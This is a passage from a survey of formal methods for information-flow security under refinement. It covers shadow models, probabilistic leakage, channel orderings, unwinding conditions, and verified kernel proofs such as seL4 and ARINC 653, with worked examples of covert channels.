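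McIver applies this method to a sender who splits a message into two parts, whose exclusive-or is the message, and gives each part to a different messenger. By the encryption lemma, neither part alone reveals anything about the message. The proof treats the messengers as separate observers. If they compared their parts, they could reconstruct the message.

McIver and Morgan's treatment of loops assumes that Low can see whether a program has terminated. Low can also count a loop's iterations, because each test of the loop condition is a visible step. Suppose a program sets a hidden counter to 0 and adds 1 until the counter equals h. It never writes to a visible variable, but the number of iterations reveals h.

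McIver and Morgan's largest example is Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. The specification publishes only whether a < b, where a and b are the fortunes. The implementation is about 30 intricate lines long, but they build it from four nested protocols, and the innermost relies on the encryption lemma. They can refine each protocol separately, and the result works for fortunes of any size.

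A developer sometimes needs to treat several steps as one during such a derivation, and McIver and Morgan prove when this is safe. Two steps are equivalent to a single atomic step if Low can deduce v's intermediate value from its initial and final values. "Set v to h, then set v to 0" fails this test. Run as two steps, it reveals h, which a single atomic step would hide.

### Shadows for systems other than programs

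Kammüller's *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* adapts the shadow to models of physical and organisational systems in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Its example is a public website that shows aircraft positions. Some locations are secretly classed as critical, and aircraft fly around them. If the website shows these detours, anyone who knows the planned routes can work out which locations are critical. In the secure version, the website shows each aircraft on its planned route, and a hidden variable records its actual position.

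Every secret component has a shadow, which initially contains all its possible values. Morgan compares the shadows of a specification and an implementation, but Kammüller requires that no step of the system change the shadow. This requirement would not suit the dining cryptographers, who must reveal whether one of them paid.

Kammüller proves that the requirement is equivalent to noninterference. The result is less informative than it sounds, because the model shrinks a shadow whenever a secret component influences a visible one, and it defines such influence as almost the negation of noninterference. The general proof is done by hand, because it covers components of different types and so cannot be expressed in Isabelle's logic. Isabelle can still check particular systems, such as the aircraft example.

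The example also shows how refinement can leak by adding information instead of removing choices. Suppose a developer adds each aircraft's speed to the website and calculates it from the real positions. The new system is a correct refinement in Kammüller's framework. But when an aircraft makes a detour, its speed does not match the displayed route, so the website reveals the critical location again.

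Kammüller gives two conditions under which a refinement preserves noninterference. The translation from the detailed system to the abstract one must match their shadows, and it must map different detailed shadows to different abstract ones. The speed display fails the first condition. The second condition also rules out some harmless refinements. For example, a developer might add a secret marker for flights with critical passengers, so that an aircraft makes a detour only if both the flight and the location are critical. This change reveals nothing, but the abstract system has no separate component for the marker, so the theorem does not apply.

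### Making insecure behaviour infeasible

Another approach keeps ordinary refinement and adds the confidentiality requirements to the specification. Banks's doctoral thesis, *On Confidentiality and Formal Methods* (2012), develops this approach for Circus, a language that combines CSP with variables. Banks pairs each behaviour of a system with another that looks the same to Low. A confidentiality requirement states which "cover stories" Low must be unable to rule out. If a behaviour has no suitable cover story, the requirement removes it from the specification.

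Suppose a program may set the visible variable l either to h or to 0, and the requirement is that Low must always consider some other value of h possible. If l ended at 5, h would have to be 5, so no cover story exists and the requirement removes that behaviour, leaving only those in which l ends at 0. If the program could only set l to h, no behaviours would remain. Banks calls this result a miracle, the usual term for a specification that no program can satisfy.

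The step from "set l to h or to 0" to "set l to h" still counts as a refinement, but developers cannot implement the result. Clarkson and Schneider exclude systems with no traces, but Banks needs them because they show that a functional requirement conflicts with a secrecy requirement.

Refinement can no longer make a system insecure, but it can make the system impossible to build. In another of Banks's examples, a program secretly sets h to 0 or 1, and whenever h is 0, Low must consider a positive value possible as a cover story. Refining the program to always set h to 1 causes no problem, because the requirement applies only when h is 0. Refining it to always set h to 0 removes the cover story and leaves no feasible program. Developers must therefore check each step for feasibility, which Banks's method does by working backwards through the program and calculating which cover stories Low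 could still rule out at each point.

In Morgan's approach, the specification determines how much Low may learn, so if it reveals too much by mistake, every refinement may reveal as much. Banks's approach instead requires developers to state which secrets matter. This takes more work, but it allows them to protect one property of a variable and publish another. It also allows them to replace an atomic choice with a choice between visible steps, as long as the extra information doesn't violate any stated requirement.

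Banks's requirements protect against a Low user who only watches, but do not guarantee protection against a High user who deliberately sends signals. Once they take effect, they also remain in force permanently, which causes difficulties when a secret has to become public, as examination questions do when the examination starts. Banks proposed a statement to lift a requirement at a chosen point, but abandoned it because it conflicted with the rules of Circus. McIver and Morgan's version of the shadow model allows the specification to include a statement that reveals the questions when the examination starts, and a refinement may then reveal them too.

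## What changes when choices have probabilities?

Morgan's shadow model does not represent how likely each value of a secret is. Suppose a program publishes the message s ⊕ k, where s is a secret bit and k is a key that is 0 nine times out of ten. The shadow of s stays the same, but anyone who assumes the message equals the secret is right 90% of the time. Adding probabilities to the model makes this leak detectable. It also limits what developers may do, because refinement cannot change a probability that the specification states exactly.

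### Why refinement cannot remove a fair coin

In *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, McIver and Morgan treat a program as a function from each starting state to a set of probability distributions over final states. A program without open choices has one distribution for each starting state. An open choice adds others, one for each way of settling it. A refinement may remove distributions but not add any, and it must leave at least one.

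| Program | Probability of heads | Refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | exactly 0.5 | only the program itself |
| Choose heads or tails, with the choice left open | anything from 0 to 1 | any coin, including one that always lands on heads |
| Toss a nearly fair coin | from 0.45 to 0.55 | any coin within this range |

The nearly fair coin comes from *Security, probability and nearly fair coins in the Cryptographers' Café* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2009), which builds it as an open choice between two coins. Here, one coin lands on heads 45% of the time and the other 55%.

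These limits apply to each starting state separately. If a fair coin sets the visible variable l, then l must be 0 half the time whether the secret h is 0 or 1, so no refinement can make l depend on h. The nearly fair coin allows a small leak, because a developer can use the 45% coin for one secret and the 55% coin for the other. If both secrets are equally likely, Low can guess the right one 55% of the time.

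### Leakage as a drop in uncertainty

McIver and Morgan's 2003 definition of leakage uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If a secret has the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a value that Low already knows has an entropy of 0. Write H(h | l) for the average uncertainty about h that remains once Low has seen l. The leakage of a program is the largest possible value of

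H(h | l) before the program runs − H(h | l) after it has run,

over all starting distributions and all ways of settling the open choices.

If a one-bit secret h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the initial value of l reveals nothing about it, Low's uncertainty is 1 bit. The choice in the program "l becomes any value" can be settled by copying h into l, which reduces the uncertainty to 0. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit secret.

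If l is instead set by a fair coin flip, its final value is independent of h. Low's final uncertainty about h is then the full entropy of h, which cannot be lower than Low's initial uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.

McIver and Morgan work out the leakage of several other programs. If h and l each have three bits, their formulas give these results:

| Program | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|
| Set l to h | 3 |
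| Set l to the remainder when h is divided by 2 | 1 |
| Set h to l | 3 |
| Add 1 to h, going from 7 back to 0 | 0 |
| Set l to any value | 3 |

"Set h to l" leaks because the definition concerns the current value of h, which Low can now read from l. "Set l to any value" leaks as much as copying the whole secret. If l had only one bit, the leak would be 1 bit, the most that l could reveal.

A program is secure under this definition if its leakage is 0, so the open specification is insecure even before refinement. Morgan's shadow model allows the specification but rules out the refinement that leaks.

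Because the definition considers the worst way of settling every choice, refinement can never increase leakage. For programs without probabilistic choices, this protection requires a condition even stricter than observational determinism. McIver and Morgan prove that such a program is secure only if the initial value of l determines its final value and the program only rearranges the possible values of h. But a program that can toss coins may show Low different results in different runs without revealing anything. In the hypothetical clinic, a fair coin could send each patient to room 1 or room 2. Observational determinism would reject this system, even though its leakage is 0.

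McIver and Morgan also wanted to let developers leave a choice open without letting it depend on the secret, so they considered a kind of choice that cannot look at h. As in Morgan's later argument for perfect recall, the usual rules of program algebra then implied that setting l to h and afterwards to 0 differs from just setting l to 0. Their "quantum model" therefore stores a separate distribution over h for each situation that Low can distinguish. Copying h into l narrows that distribution to a single value, and overwriting l does not restore it. In this model, "set l to h" does not refine a choice that cannot see h. McIver and colleagues recount putting the model aside because of its complexity and looking for a simpler intermediate step, which led to the shadow.

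### A guessing game with a guaranteed bound

Some security requirements are about whether an attack succeeds, rather than how much Low learns. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (Cock, 2012) gives the example of a program that compares a guess with a secret string. The comparison takes longer when more of the initial characters match, so an attacker can use the response times to improve the next guess. A reasonable requirement is that the attacker probably won't find the secret within a certain number of attempts.

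Cock built a package for the proof assistant Isabelle that can prove such bounds for programs with both open and probabilistic choices. He first considers a program in which h holds a secret bit and an open choice sets l to 0 or 1. No starting state can guarantee the requirement that l differ from h, because the choice might always produce the value of h. The specification therefore fails the test, so nobody can mistake it for a secure one.

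He then models a guessing attack in two steps:

1. The program sets h to 0 or 1, with the choice left open.
2. The attacker's guess, l, is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.

The guess is wrong with probability 1/2 however the program settles its choice. A developer may refine the first step to "set h to 0", and the probability is still 1/2. Replacing the second step with "set l to h" would reduce the probability of a wrong guess to 0, so it is not a refinement. In general, the guaranteed probability is the minimum over all ways of settling the open choices. Refinement leaves fewer ways, so the minimum cannot fall.

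The order of the steps matters. If the attacker guessed first, the program could resolve its choice by copying the guess into h, and the guaranteed probability would be 0.

Cock's proof also applies only to an attacker who guesses at random. If the program always sets h to 0, an attacker who has read the program will guess 0 and succeed every time. The password generator that always produces the same password has the same fault. To protect against an attacker who has read the program, the specification must give the probability of each secret as well as each guess.

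A larger example is the Monty Hall game, in which a host hides a prize behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door at random, the host opens a different door that does not hide the prize, and the contestant may then switch. The example leaves the host's choices open. Cock uses the package to prove that a contestant who switches wins with probability at least 2/3, however the host makes those choices.

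### Observations that are equally likely for different secrets

Developers can also use probabilities to check whether an implementation reveals more than its specification. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement* (2001), Heisel, Pfitzmann and Santen give each system a "window", a channel that carries everything Low can observe. The specification's window carries what Low is allowed to see, and the implementation's window carries what developers cannot hide from Low.

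In the paper's example, a sender transmits messages over an untrusted network. The specification's window shows only the length of each message. The implementation encrypts each message with a random key, and its window shows the encrypted message. Low inevitably sees more data than the specification includes, but these data must reveal nothing about a message except its length.

Apart from being correct in the ordinary sense, the implementation must satisfy a condition on probabilities. Let r and s be any two runs of the specification that look the same through its window, and let t be anything Low might see through the implementation's window. Then

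P(Low sees t, given that the system carries out r) = P(Low sees t, given that it carries out s).

If t were more likely for r than for s, seeing it would be evidence for r. For encryption, the condition becomes

P(enc(m, k) = c) = P(enc(m′, k) = c)

for all messages m and m′ of the same length and every encrypted message c. If exactly one key turns any given message into any given encrypted message, this gives the usual requirement that all keys be equally likely. The key that is 0 nine times out of ten fails, although it satisfies Morgan's key-complete condition, which requires only that a suitable key exist.

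Heisel and colleagues proved that developers can apply this kind of refinement in several steps, but left open whether developers can refine one part of a system separately. A year later, *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional — Sometimes*, by Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, showed that in general developers cannot.

The counterexample adds a second component, which receives a value from the transmission system and makes it public. This value is always 0 in the specification, but the implementation sends the encryption key. This counts as a correct refinement because developers may translate concrete data into abstract data, and here the translation maps every key to 0. The transmission system on its own is secure, since Low cannot see the value that passes between the components. But in the whole system, Low sees both the encrypted message and the key, and can read the message.

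Morgan's rule would reject this step because the rule also compares hidden values, and the key is not 0. Santen and colleagues instead add a condition, called non-disclosure, on the extra observations that the surrounding system makes possible. Roughly, if two runs look the same under the specification, anything these observations let Low distinguish must be equally likely in both. When this condition holds, refining a component also refines the whole system. Developers must therefore know something about where they will use a component before they can rely on the proof.

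The requirement of equal probabilities also rules out even a slight bias, and no real coin is exactly fair. To explore this, McIver and colleagues imagine that the dining cryptographers meet at the same café every day. If one of them says "I paid" every time, the waitress can conclude that this cryptographer either always pays or never does. The coins must also have been completely biased, since otherwise the answer would sometimes have changed.

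Less extreme biases reveal less. Suppose a program repeatedly tosses a coin c and reveals whether it matches a secret bit h, which may change from day to day. If a bit is 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2, call ε its bias. When c and h are independent, the biases satisfy

ε(matches) = ε(c) × ε(h).

If the coin c is 1 on 60% of days and h is 1 on 90%, their biases are 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.16, so they match on 58% of days. Someone who sees only whether they match can infer that h has a bias of at least 0.16 in one direction or the other, without knowing the coin's bias. With a fair coin, the matches would reveal nothing about the bias of h.

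### Refinement between channels

A more general approach ranks systems by how much they leak, without requiring the leakage to be 0. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) represents a system as a channel, which is a table with a row for each secret and a column for each possible observation. Each entry gives the probability of that observation for that secret, so every row adds up to 1 and no choice is left without a probability.

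Here are two channels for a secret bit. C reveals the bit exactly, while D reports the wrong bit a quarter of the time:

| Secret | C: Low sees 0 | C: Low sees 1 | D: Low sees 0 | D: Low sees 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A developer can build D by taking the output of C and flipping it with probability 0.25. In general, D refines C if D is C followed by further processing that does not look at the secret again:

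C ⊑ D exactly when there is a channel R such that D = CR.

CR is the ordinary matrix product of C and R. Its entry for a secret x and a final observation z is Σ C(x, y)R(y, z), summed over every intermediate observation y.

To see how much the noise helps, consider an attacker who has one chance to guess the secret. The prior π gives the probability of each secret before the attacker sees anything. For each observation, the best guess is the secret that is now most likely, so the overall chance of success is

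V(π, C) = Σ max π(x)C(x, y),

where the maximum is over the secrets x and the sum is over the observations y. If both bits are equally likely, the attacker succeeds half the time without an observation. With C, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. With D, it is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75. The drop in entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits.

D cannot be refined back into C, because that would require a table R with entries of 1.5 and −0.5, which are not probabilities. Once the system has added noise, no later step can remove it without access to the secret.

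"Set l to a fair coin" corresponds to a channel with 0.5 in every entry, and "set l to h" corresponds to C. The coin channel refines C but not the reverse, so this relation excludes the leak that causes the refinement paradox. However, the relation compares only leakage. D refines C even if the intended user needs the correct bit, so developers must check separately that the system works as intended.

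### Every prior and every goal

A single measure of leakage can be misleading. Suppose a password is "password" half the time and otherwise a random 64-bit key. An attacker who tries "password" first succeeds half the time, even though the password's entropy is about 33 bits. The chance of guessing the whole secret in one try can also be the wrong measure, since an attacker may want only part of it or may have several attempts.

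McIver and colleagues therefore use gain functions. A gain function g(w, x) states how much an attacker gains from choosing the action w when the secret is x. It can reward guesses that are close to the secret, guesses about one of its properties, or success within a given number of attempts. The attacker's best average gain is

V_g(π, C) = Σ max Σ π(x)C(x, y)g(w, x),

where the outer sum is over observations y, the maximum is over actions w, and the inner sum is over secrets x. The main theorem is that

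C ⊑ D exactly when V_g(π, C) ≥ V_g(π, D) for every prior π and every gain function g.

D is C followed by further processing exactly when D leaks no more than C, whatever the attacker knows beforehand and wants to achieve.

One direction is easy to prove. If D = CR, an attacker who sees the output of C can apply R to it and then act as if the result had come from D. Access to C is therefore at least as useful as access to D.

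For the other direction, suppose that D is not C followed by any R. Treat each table as a point in space, with its entries as coordinates. The tables of the form CR make up a closed, convex set, and D lies outside it, so a flat surface separates D from the set. The coefficients of this surface, after some rescaling, give a gain function for which D leaks more than C when all secrets are equally likely. Testing every gain function on the uniform prior is therefore enough. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) also uses this fact to compare privacy mechanisms.

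The easy direction was already known, and the 2014 paper settled the other direction, which researchers had called the Coriaceous Conjecture. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) identifies the ordering as the Blackwell order from statistics and cites David Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing experiments.

McIver and colleagues give two channels that show why the theorem needs so many gain functions. In a clinic version, a test result is negative, unclear or positive, and the waiting-room screen shows a symbol chosen with these probabilities:

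| Test result | System A: circle | System A: square | System B: circle | System B: square | System B: star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Positive | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Whatever the prior, an attacker who wants to name the exact result never does better with A than with B. If all three results are equally likely, the chances of success are 17/36 with A and 18/36 with B. But an attacker who only wants to know whether the result is positive can guess "not positive" without seeing the screen and be right 24 times out of 36. B doesn't improve on this, while A raises the chance to 25/36. A therefore does not refine B, even though it looks safer when only exact guesses are considered.

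Some of these gain functions may represent goals no real attacker has, but McIver and colleagues argue that it is prudent to assume as little as possible about attackers. They also cite an earlier result for programs, which shows that the chance of guessing the exact secret is enough if one compares the programs inside every larger program that might contain them. A goal that seems unusual for a program on its own can therefore become an ordinary guess at the secret in a larger program.

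### Single runs and limited computing power

The theorem compares averages over all runs, but further processing can still help an attacker in a particular run. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes a health database that reports whether it contains a case of a certain disease. The system gives the true answer with probability 2/3. Its developers then add a step that leaves "no" unchanged but changes "yes" to "no" half the time. If the true answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the added step lowers the attacker's average chance of guessing it correctly from 2/3 to 7/12.

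Suppose the true answer is "no", the original system reports "yes", and the added step changes it back to "no". An attacker would have guessed wrongly from the original report but guesses correctly from the final one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it matters for a monitor that decides during a run whether to stop the system. Soares and colleagues therefore distinguish the attacker's beliefs from the best available information about the secret, and judge the attacker's success by that information.

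The theorem also assumes that attackers have unlimited computing power. McIver and colleagues compare two channels whose secret is a large prime p. One publishes p², and the other publishes pq, where q is a slightly longer random prime. Both outputs determine p, so each channel refines the other. But a computer can find the square root of p² quickly, whereas no one knows an efficient way to factor pq. McIver and colleagues expect a weaker guarantee to hold for attackers with limited computing power, in which D leaks no more than C if D = CR and a computer can carry out R efficiently.

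## How is security carried from specification to code in real systems?

A proof that a specification is secure is useful only if the code that runs is secure in the same sense. Proofs about operating systems and compilers mostly achieve this without probabilities. They group states that an observer cannot tell apart, then require each refinement step to treat the states in a group alike.

### Correcting an unsafe refinement step

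In 2001, Mantel introduced operators that correct a refinement step as a developer makes it. The developer lists the behaviours to remove, and the operator adjusts the list so that the system stays secure.

Mantel's main definition of security is the perfect security property, which Zakinthinos and Lee proposed in 1997. It has two parts:

- Every possible run must also be possible without High's events, so Low can never be certain that High has done anything.
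- If High could have performed an event at some point, and only Low acted afterwards, the run with that event added must also be possible. Low therefore cannot rule out an event that High was able to perform.

Developers rarely check whole runs. They instead choose an equivalence relation ~ between states and prove two facts about single steps, called unwinding conditions:

- If one of High's events takes the system from state s to state s′, then s ~ s′.
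- If s ~ s′ and Low can perform an event in s, then Low can also perform it in s′, and the two resulting states are equivalent.

Together, these conditions imply the perfect security property.

The leak in Mantel's three-event example violates the second condition. In the clinic version, a state records whether a ticket, a result and a screen refresh have happened, and two states are equivalent if they differ only in whether the doctor has entered a result. Requiring a ticket or a result before the screen can refresh rules out a refresh in the state where nothing has happened, but not in the equivalent state where the doctor's result is the only event so far.

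Mantel has two operators for repairing such a step. Let N be the set of pairs (s, e) for which the developer wants to remove event e from state s. The stricter operator removes a Low event from s if N asks for its removal from *any* state equivalent to s. The more lenient operator removes it only if N asks for its removal from *every* state equivalent to s. In the example, they give these results:

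| Version | Can the screen refresh when nothing has happened? | Can it refresh when only the doctor has acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Original specification | yes | yes |
| Developer's version | no | yes |
| Stricter operator | no | no |
| More lenient operator | yes | yes |

With the stricter operator, the screen refreshes only after a patient has taken a ticket. With the more lenient one, it can still refresh at any time, despite the developer's decision. Mantel's developer had also asked to remove the events that would have followed an early refresh, since that refresh was supposed to be impossible. Of these, the lenient operator removes only the doctor's event. The resulting system is secure, but if the screen refreshes before anyone else has acted, the doctor cannot enter a result until a patient takes a ticket, which is hardly what the developer intended.

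Both operators remove High's events exactly as requested. The unwinding conditions restrict only those High events that remain, so removing one cannot violate them.

Mantel proves that if ~ is the smallest relation satisfying the unwinding conditions, the stricter operator removes as little as possible beyond what the developer requested, and the lenient one grants as many requests as it safely can. A larger relation might treat states as equivalent just because they offer Low the same events, which could force the strict operator to remove more than necessary. The result covers one decision at a time, and the request may concern only High's events or a single Low event in equivalent states. After a step, the relation may no longer be the smallest, and Mantel leaves open how to find the smallest one in practice.

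The operators can also handle several observers at once, which avoids the problem Jacob found when developers secure a system for one observer after another. Suppose an event is visible to two observers, one who cannot tell state s from s′ and another who cannot tell s′ from s″. If the developer removes the event from s, the strict operator removes it from all three states.

These operators require a proof by unwinding conditions, but developers can first refine a specification in the ordinary way, prove the conditions at any stage, and use the operators from then on. Some definitions of security also limit what developers may remove. Forward correctability, for example, requires the system to accept every input in every state, so its operator keeps all inputs even if a developer tries to remove some.

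### Processes with internal steps

Mantel assumes that an event in a given state always leads to the same next state. In *Refinement Operators and Information Flow Security*, Bossi, Focardi and colleagues drop this assumption. They work with a process algebra, a notation similar to CSP, and give conditions for checking a refinement instead of operators for repairing it.

A general unwinding condition requires that whenever one of High's actions takes the process from state F to state G, F can also reach, without that action, a state G′ that looks the same to Low as G. Changing what "looks the same" means, or how F may reach G′, gives different definitions of security. One definition requires G′ to be F itself, so High's action must make no difference that Low can detect. Another lets the process reach G′ through any number of internal steps, including none.

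Their refinements map each state of the specification to at most one state of the implementation, and the specification must be able to simulate the implementation. The main theorem adds a condition that keeps the system secure. If two states look the same to Low, the refinement must either drop both or keep both, and if it keeps them, they must still look the same. It must treat the connection between F and G′ in the same way.

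Bossi and colleagues illustrate this with a memory cell that holds one bit. High can read and write the cell, while Low can only write to it, so Low learns nothing about its contents. Removing High's ability to write a 1 doesn't cause a leak. But suppose a developer lets Low only reset the cell to 0, and only when it contains a 1. Low still can't read the cell, but a successful reset reveals that it contained a 1. The theorem rules out this refinement because Low can now distinguish the states with 0 and 1, which it couldn't do before. Allowing the reset in both states would prevent the leak.

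Internal steps can also be necessary for security. Suppose a system starts as a choice between a cell that High can write to but Low cannot read and a cell that Low can read but High cannot write to. If High writes a value, the system becomes the first cell, so Low can detect the write by trying to read. Bossi and colleagues fix this by adding an internal step with which each cell can select itself, so the system may become unreadable to Low without any action by High. Deleting those internal steps is a correct refinement in the ordinary sense, but it restores the leak. The theorem excludes this refinement because it requires a refinement to preserve the way the system reaches the matching state.

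### What must a simulation preserve?

Proofs about large programs usually relate the states of the implementation to those of the specification. In an ordinary simulation, the initial states must match, and whenever the implementation takes a step, the specification must be able to take zero or more steps to a state that matches the new one. Every run of the implementation then corresponds to a run of the specification.

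The developer decides which parts of the two states have to agree, and may leave out something that an observer can see. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an operating system whose threads exchange messages. According to the specification, sending a message adds it to the receiver's queue if the flow policy permits this and the queue has room. Otherwise, nothing happens. One implementation also tells the sender when the queue is full. If the simulation compares only the messages in the queues, this implementation is a correct refinement, because the extra reply does not change any queue.

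The reply nevertheless creates a covert channel, an unintended means of communication. Suppose thread 1 may send information to thread 2, but thread 2 may not send information to thread 1. Thread 1 fills thread 2's queue. Thread 2 then either removes a message or leaves the queue full, and the reply to thread 1's next attempt to send reveals which. Murray's data diode had the same kind of leak.

Sun and colleagues add a condition that relates the simulation to what each observer can see. Suppose implementation states s₁ and s₂ match specification states σ₁ and σ₂. For every observer d,

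s₁ and s₂ look the same to d exactly when σ₁ and σ₂ look the same to d.

The "queue full" reply violates this condition. Two specification states that differ only in whether thread 2's queue is full look the same to thread 1, but the matching implementation states do not, because thread 1 would receive a different reply in each.

With this condition, a proof about the specification carries over to the implementation. Suppose a step by thread 2 in the specification never changes what thread 1 can see. If the implementation moves from s to s′ when thread 2 acts, the specification makes a matching move from σ to σ′. Thread 1 cannot tell σ from σ′, so by the condition it cannot tell s from s′ either.

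In *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019) describe a similar rule for programs with an initial and a final state. Final states may match only final states. At the start and end, the Low variables must agree in two runs of the implementation exactly when they agree in the matching runs of the specification.

This kind of condition prevents a simulation from overlooking details, but it does not resolve the refinement paradox. When "set v to h" implements a choice of v between 0 and 1, the simulation can require the two programs to agree on both v and h. Any two states then look the same to Low in one program exactly when they do in the other, but the implementation still leaks h. A complete method must also handle choices that the specification leaves open.

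### Kernels without visible choices

Sun and colleagues deal with open choices through their second requirement on the specification. If two states look the same to an observer, the states that result from the same action must also look the same to that observer. When the flow policy lets the acting thread send information to the observer, this applies only if the starting states also look the same to the acting thread. Identical starting states look the same to everyone, so any two outcomes of an action from the same state must look the same to every observer. The specification that sets v to 0 or 1 is therefore not secure if Low can see v.

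This requirement amounts to observational determinism for single actions. According to Sun and colleagues, the proofs for the operating-system kernels seL4 and CertiKOS use the same strategy. Suppose a kernel's specification said that a program asking for memory could receive any free address. The program would see the address, so the proof could not use this specification even if the finished kernel picked addresses without regard to secrets. Developers would have to specify a rule for choosing the address based only on information the program was allowed to learn. They could leave a choice open only if no observer could see its result.

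seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core on which other software runs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, prepared the proof by formulating noninterference for kernels and finding unwinding conditions that are both sufficient and necessary for it. They formulated an intransitive version, in which information may pass from A to B and from B to C even though A may not send it directly to C. This allows a trusted component in the middle to control what passes through. They also developed rules for proving the conditions about programs with nondeterministic steps.

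In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) then completed the proof for the kernel's implementation. To their knowledge, it was the first complete, machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. They stress that, unlike earlier proofs for kernels, it applies to the actual 8,830 lines of C code. A mistake in translating the design into C would therefore make the proof fail.

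David Costanzo, Zhong Shao and Ronghui Gu published a corresponding proof for CertiKOS in 2016, covering both C and assembly code. Like the seL4 proof, it is for a sequential system. A concurrent version of CertiKOS has a proof that its message passing refines its specification, but Sun and colleagues note that it does not address security.

Sun and colleagues consider these kernels evidence that banning visible nondeterminism does little harm in practice. The kernels show that developers can specify substantial software without it. They are less informative about systems that need visible variation, such as a password generator, or about specifications meant to leave decisions to others.

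### Leaks between the steps of an operation

In a sequential system, a proof can compare the states before and after a complete operation. When several processors run at once, a thread may also see what happens in between. Sun and colleagues' message system has a second flaw that only becomes visible this way. The kernel counts the attempts to send messages to each thread, and an insecure version of the send operation works as follows:

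1. Add 1 to the receiver's counter.
2. Check whether the flow policy allows the message.
3. If it does not, subtract 1 from the counter.

Suppose thread 2 is not allowed to send information to thread 1, but tries to send a message anyway. The operation ends with the counter at its original value, so a proof that compares only the states before and after will not reveal the leak. But if thread 1 is running on another processor, it may see the counter go up before it goes down again. Thread 2 can therefore send a bit by choosing whether to attempt a message.

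Sun and colleagues' solution is to map the individual steps of the implementation to steps of the specification. Every implementation step must be of one of two kinds:

- A silent step leaves the specification in the same state.
- Any other step corresponds to one particular step of the specification, and the same thread must perform both.

The specification and implementation usually have the same flow policy. If their policies differ, the implementation's must permit every flow that the specification's permits, because the proof does not cover flows that only the implementation's policy forbids.

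This excludes the counter flaw. The specification has no step that increases a counter and then reduces it again, so the increase would have to be silent. The states before and after the increase would then match the same specification state, so they would have to look the same to thread 1, but they don't, because thread 1 can see the counter change.

A secure implementation also has intermediate steps, but it hides them with a lock. While one thread holds the lock on a queue, no other thread can read the queue. The proof uses an extra variable, which has no effect on the program, to record the queue as it was when a thread last released the lock. Suppose the queue contains message a and a thread adds b:

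| Implementation step | Actual queue | Queue that others last saw | Queue in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire the lock | a | a | a |
| Write the message and update the size | a, b | a | a |
| Release the lock | a, b | a, b | a, b |

The earlier steps are silent, and only the release corresponds to a step of the specification, which adds the message all at once. Sun and colleagues prove these facts for each processor separately, to avoid examining every order in which the processors could act. Each proof shows that its processor changes a queue only while holding the lock, and assumes that the others do the same.

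Requiring the same thread to perform both steps prevents a different error. Suppose thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, and thread 2 may send them to thread 3, but thread 1 may not send them directly to thread 3. A faulty check in the implementation lets thread 1 do so anyway. The resulting queue looks the same as if thread 2 had sent the message, which the specification allows.

Sun and colleagues argue that an earlier method, transparent trace refinement, can miss this error. Researchers had used it to verify SeKVM, a version of the Linux program that runs virtual machines. The method requires every implementation step that changes an observer's view to match a specification step that also changes it. This is enough if no information may pass between the parties, because the specification then has no such steps. But if some flows are permitted, a forbidden flow in the implementation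 can match a permitted one in the specification. SeKVM's developers handled permitted flows by replacing the released data with harmless data in the model. Sun and colleagues object that this makes it unclear what the proof guarantees about the real system.

Other recent proofs avoid the problem by turning security into requirements on single traces, which every refinement preserves. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 proof for VeriSMo, a module that protects confidential virtual machines, but note that its method cannot handle intransitive flow policies. Their own method bans visible nondeterminism and cannot handle specifications that need steps in which nothing changes, which may occur in proofs about compilers. It also assumes that secrets do not influence which thread the scheduler picks. Within that limit, the scheduler may pick any ready thread, because the ban applies only to the outcomes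 of a single action, and actions by different threads count as different actions.

### An avionics standard and an auction

Sun and colleagues tested their method on the 2019 version of ARINC 653, an avionics standard for operating systems that separate applications into partitions. This version covers multicore processors. Partitions may exchange messages only through channels that the system's designers have configured. Information may also pass from a scheduler to the partitions it controls, but never from a partition to a scheduler.

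They found two covert channels that researchers had already reported in the single-core standard:

- **Full queues:** the operation for sending a message returns one result if the queue has room and another if it is full. The receiver can therefore signal to the sender, even if the only configured channel goes the other way.
- **Port identifiers:** partitions send and receive messages through numbered ports, but the standard does not require the system to check who owns a port. A program can guess the number of another partition's port and use it.

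Checking who owns a port closes the second channel and has few drawbacks. Sun and colleagues closed the first by letting the system silently discard messages when a queue is full. They proved that the revised system is secure, but senders can no longer tell whether a message was lost, which may be a serious disadvantage in safety-critical software.

The other case study is a sealed-bid auction. Bidders send bids to a server, the server passes information to a publisher, and the publisher announces the result to the bidders. The flow policy forbids the server from sending anything directly to a bidder. That policy alone does not limit what the publisher may announce, so Sun and colleagues also prove that no information about bids is released before the auction closes. Afterwards, the publisher can reveal only the highest bid, and only if it exceeds the reserve price.

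Both proofs are formal and machine-checked in Isabelle. Their sizes, in lines, are as follows:

| Part | ARINC 653 | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the implementation | 260 | 202 |
| Specification | 140 | 137 |
| Simulation relation and step mapping | 57 | 53 |
| Additional security checks | 48 | 46 |
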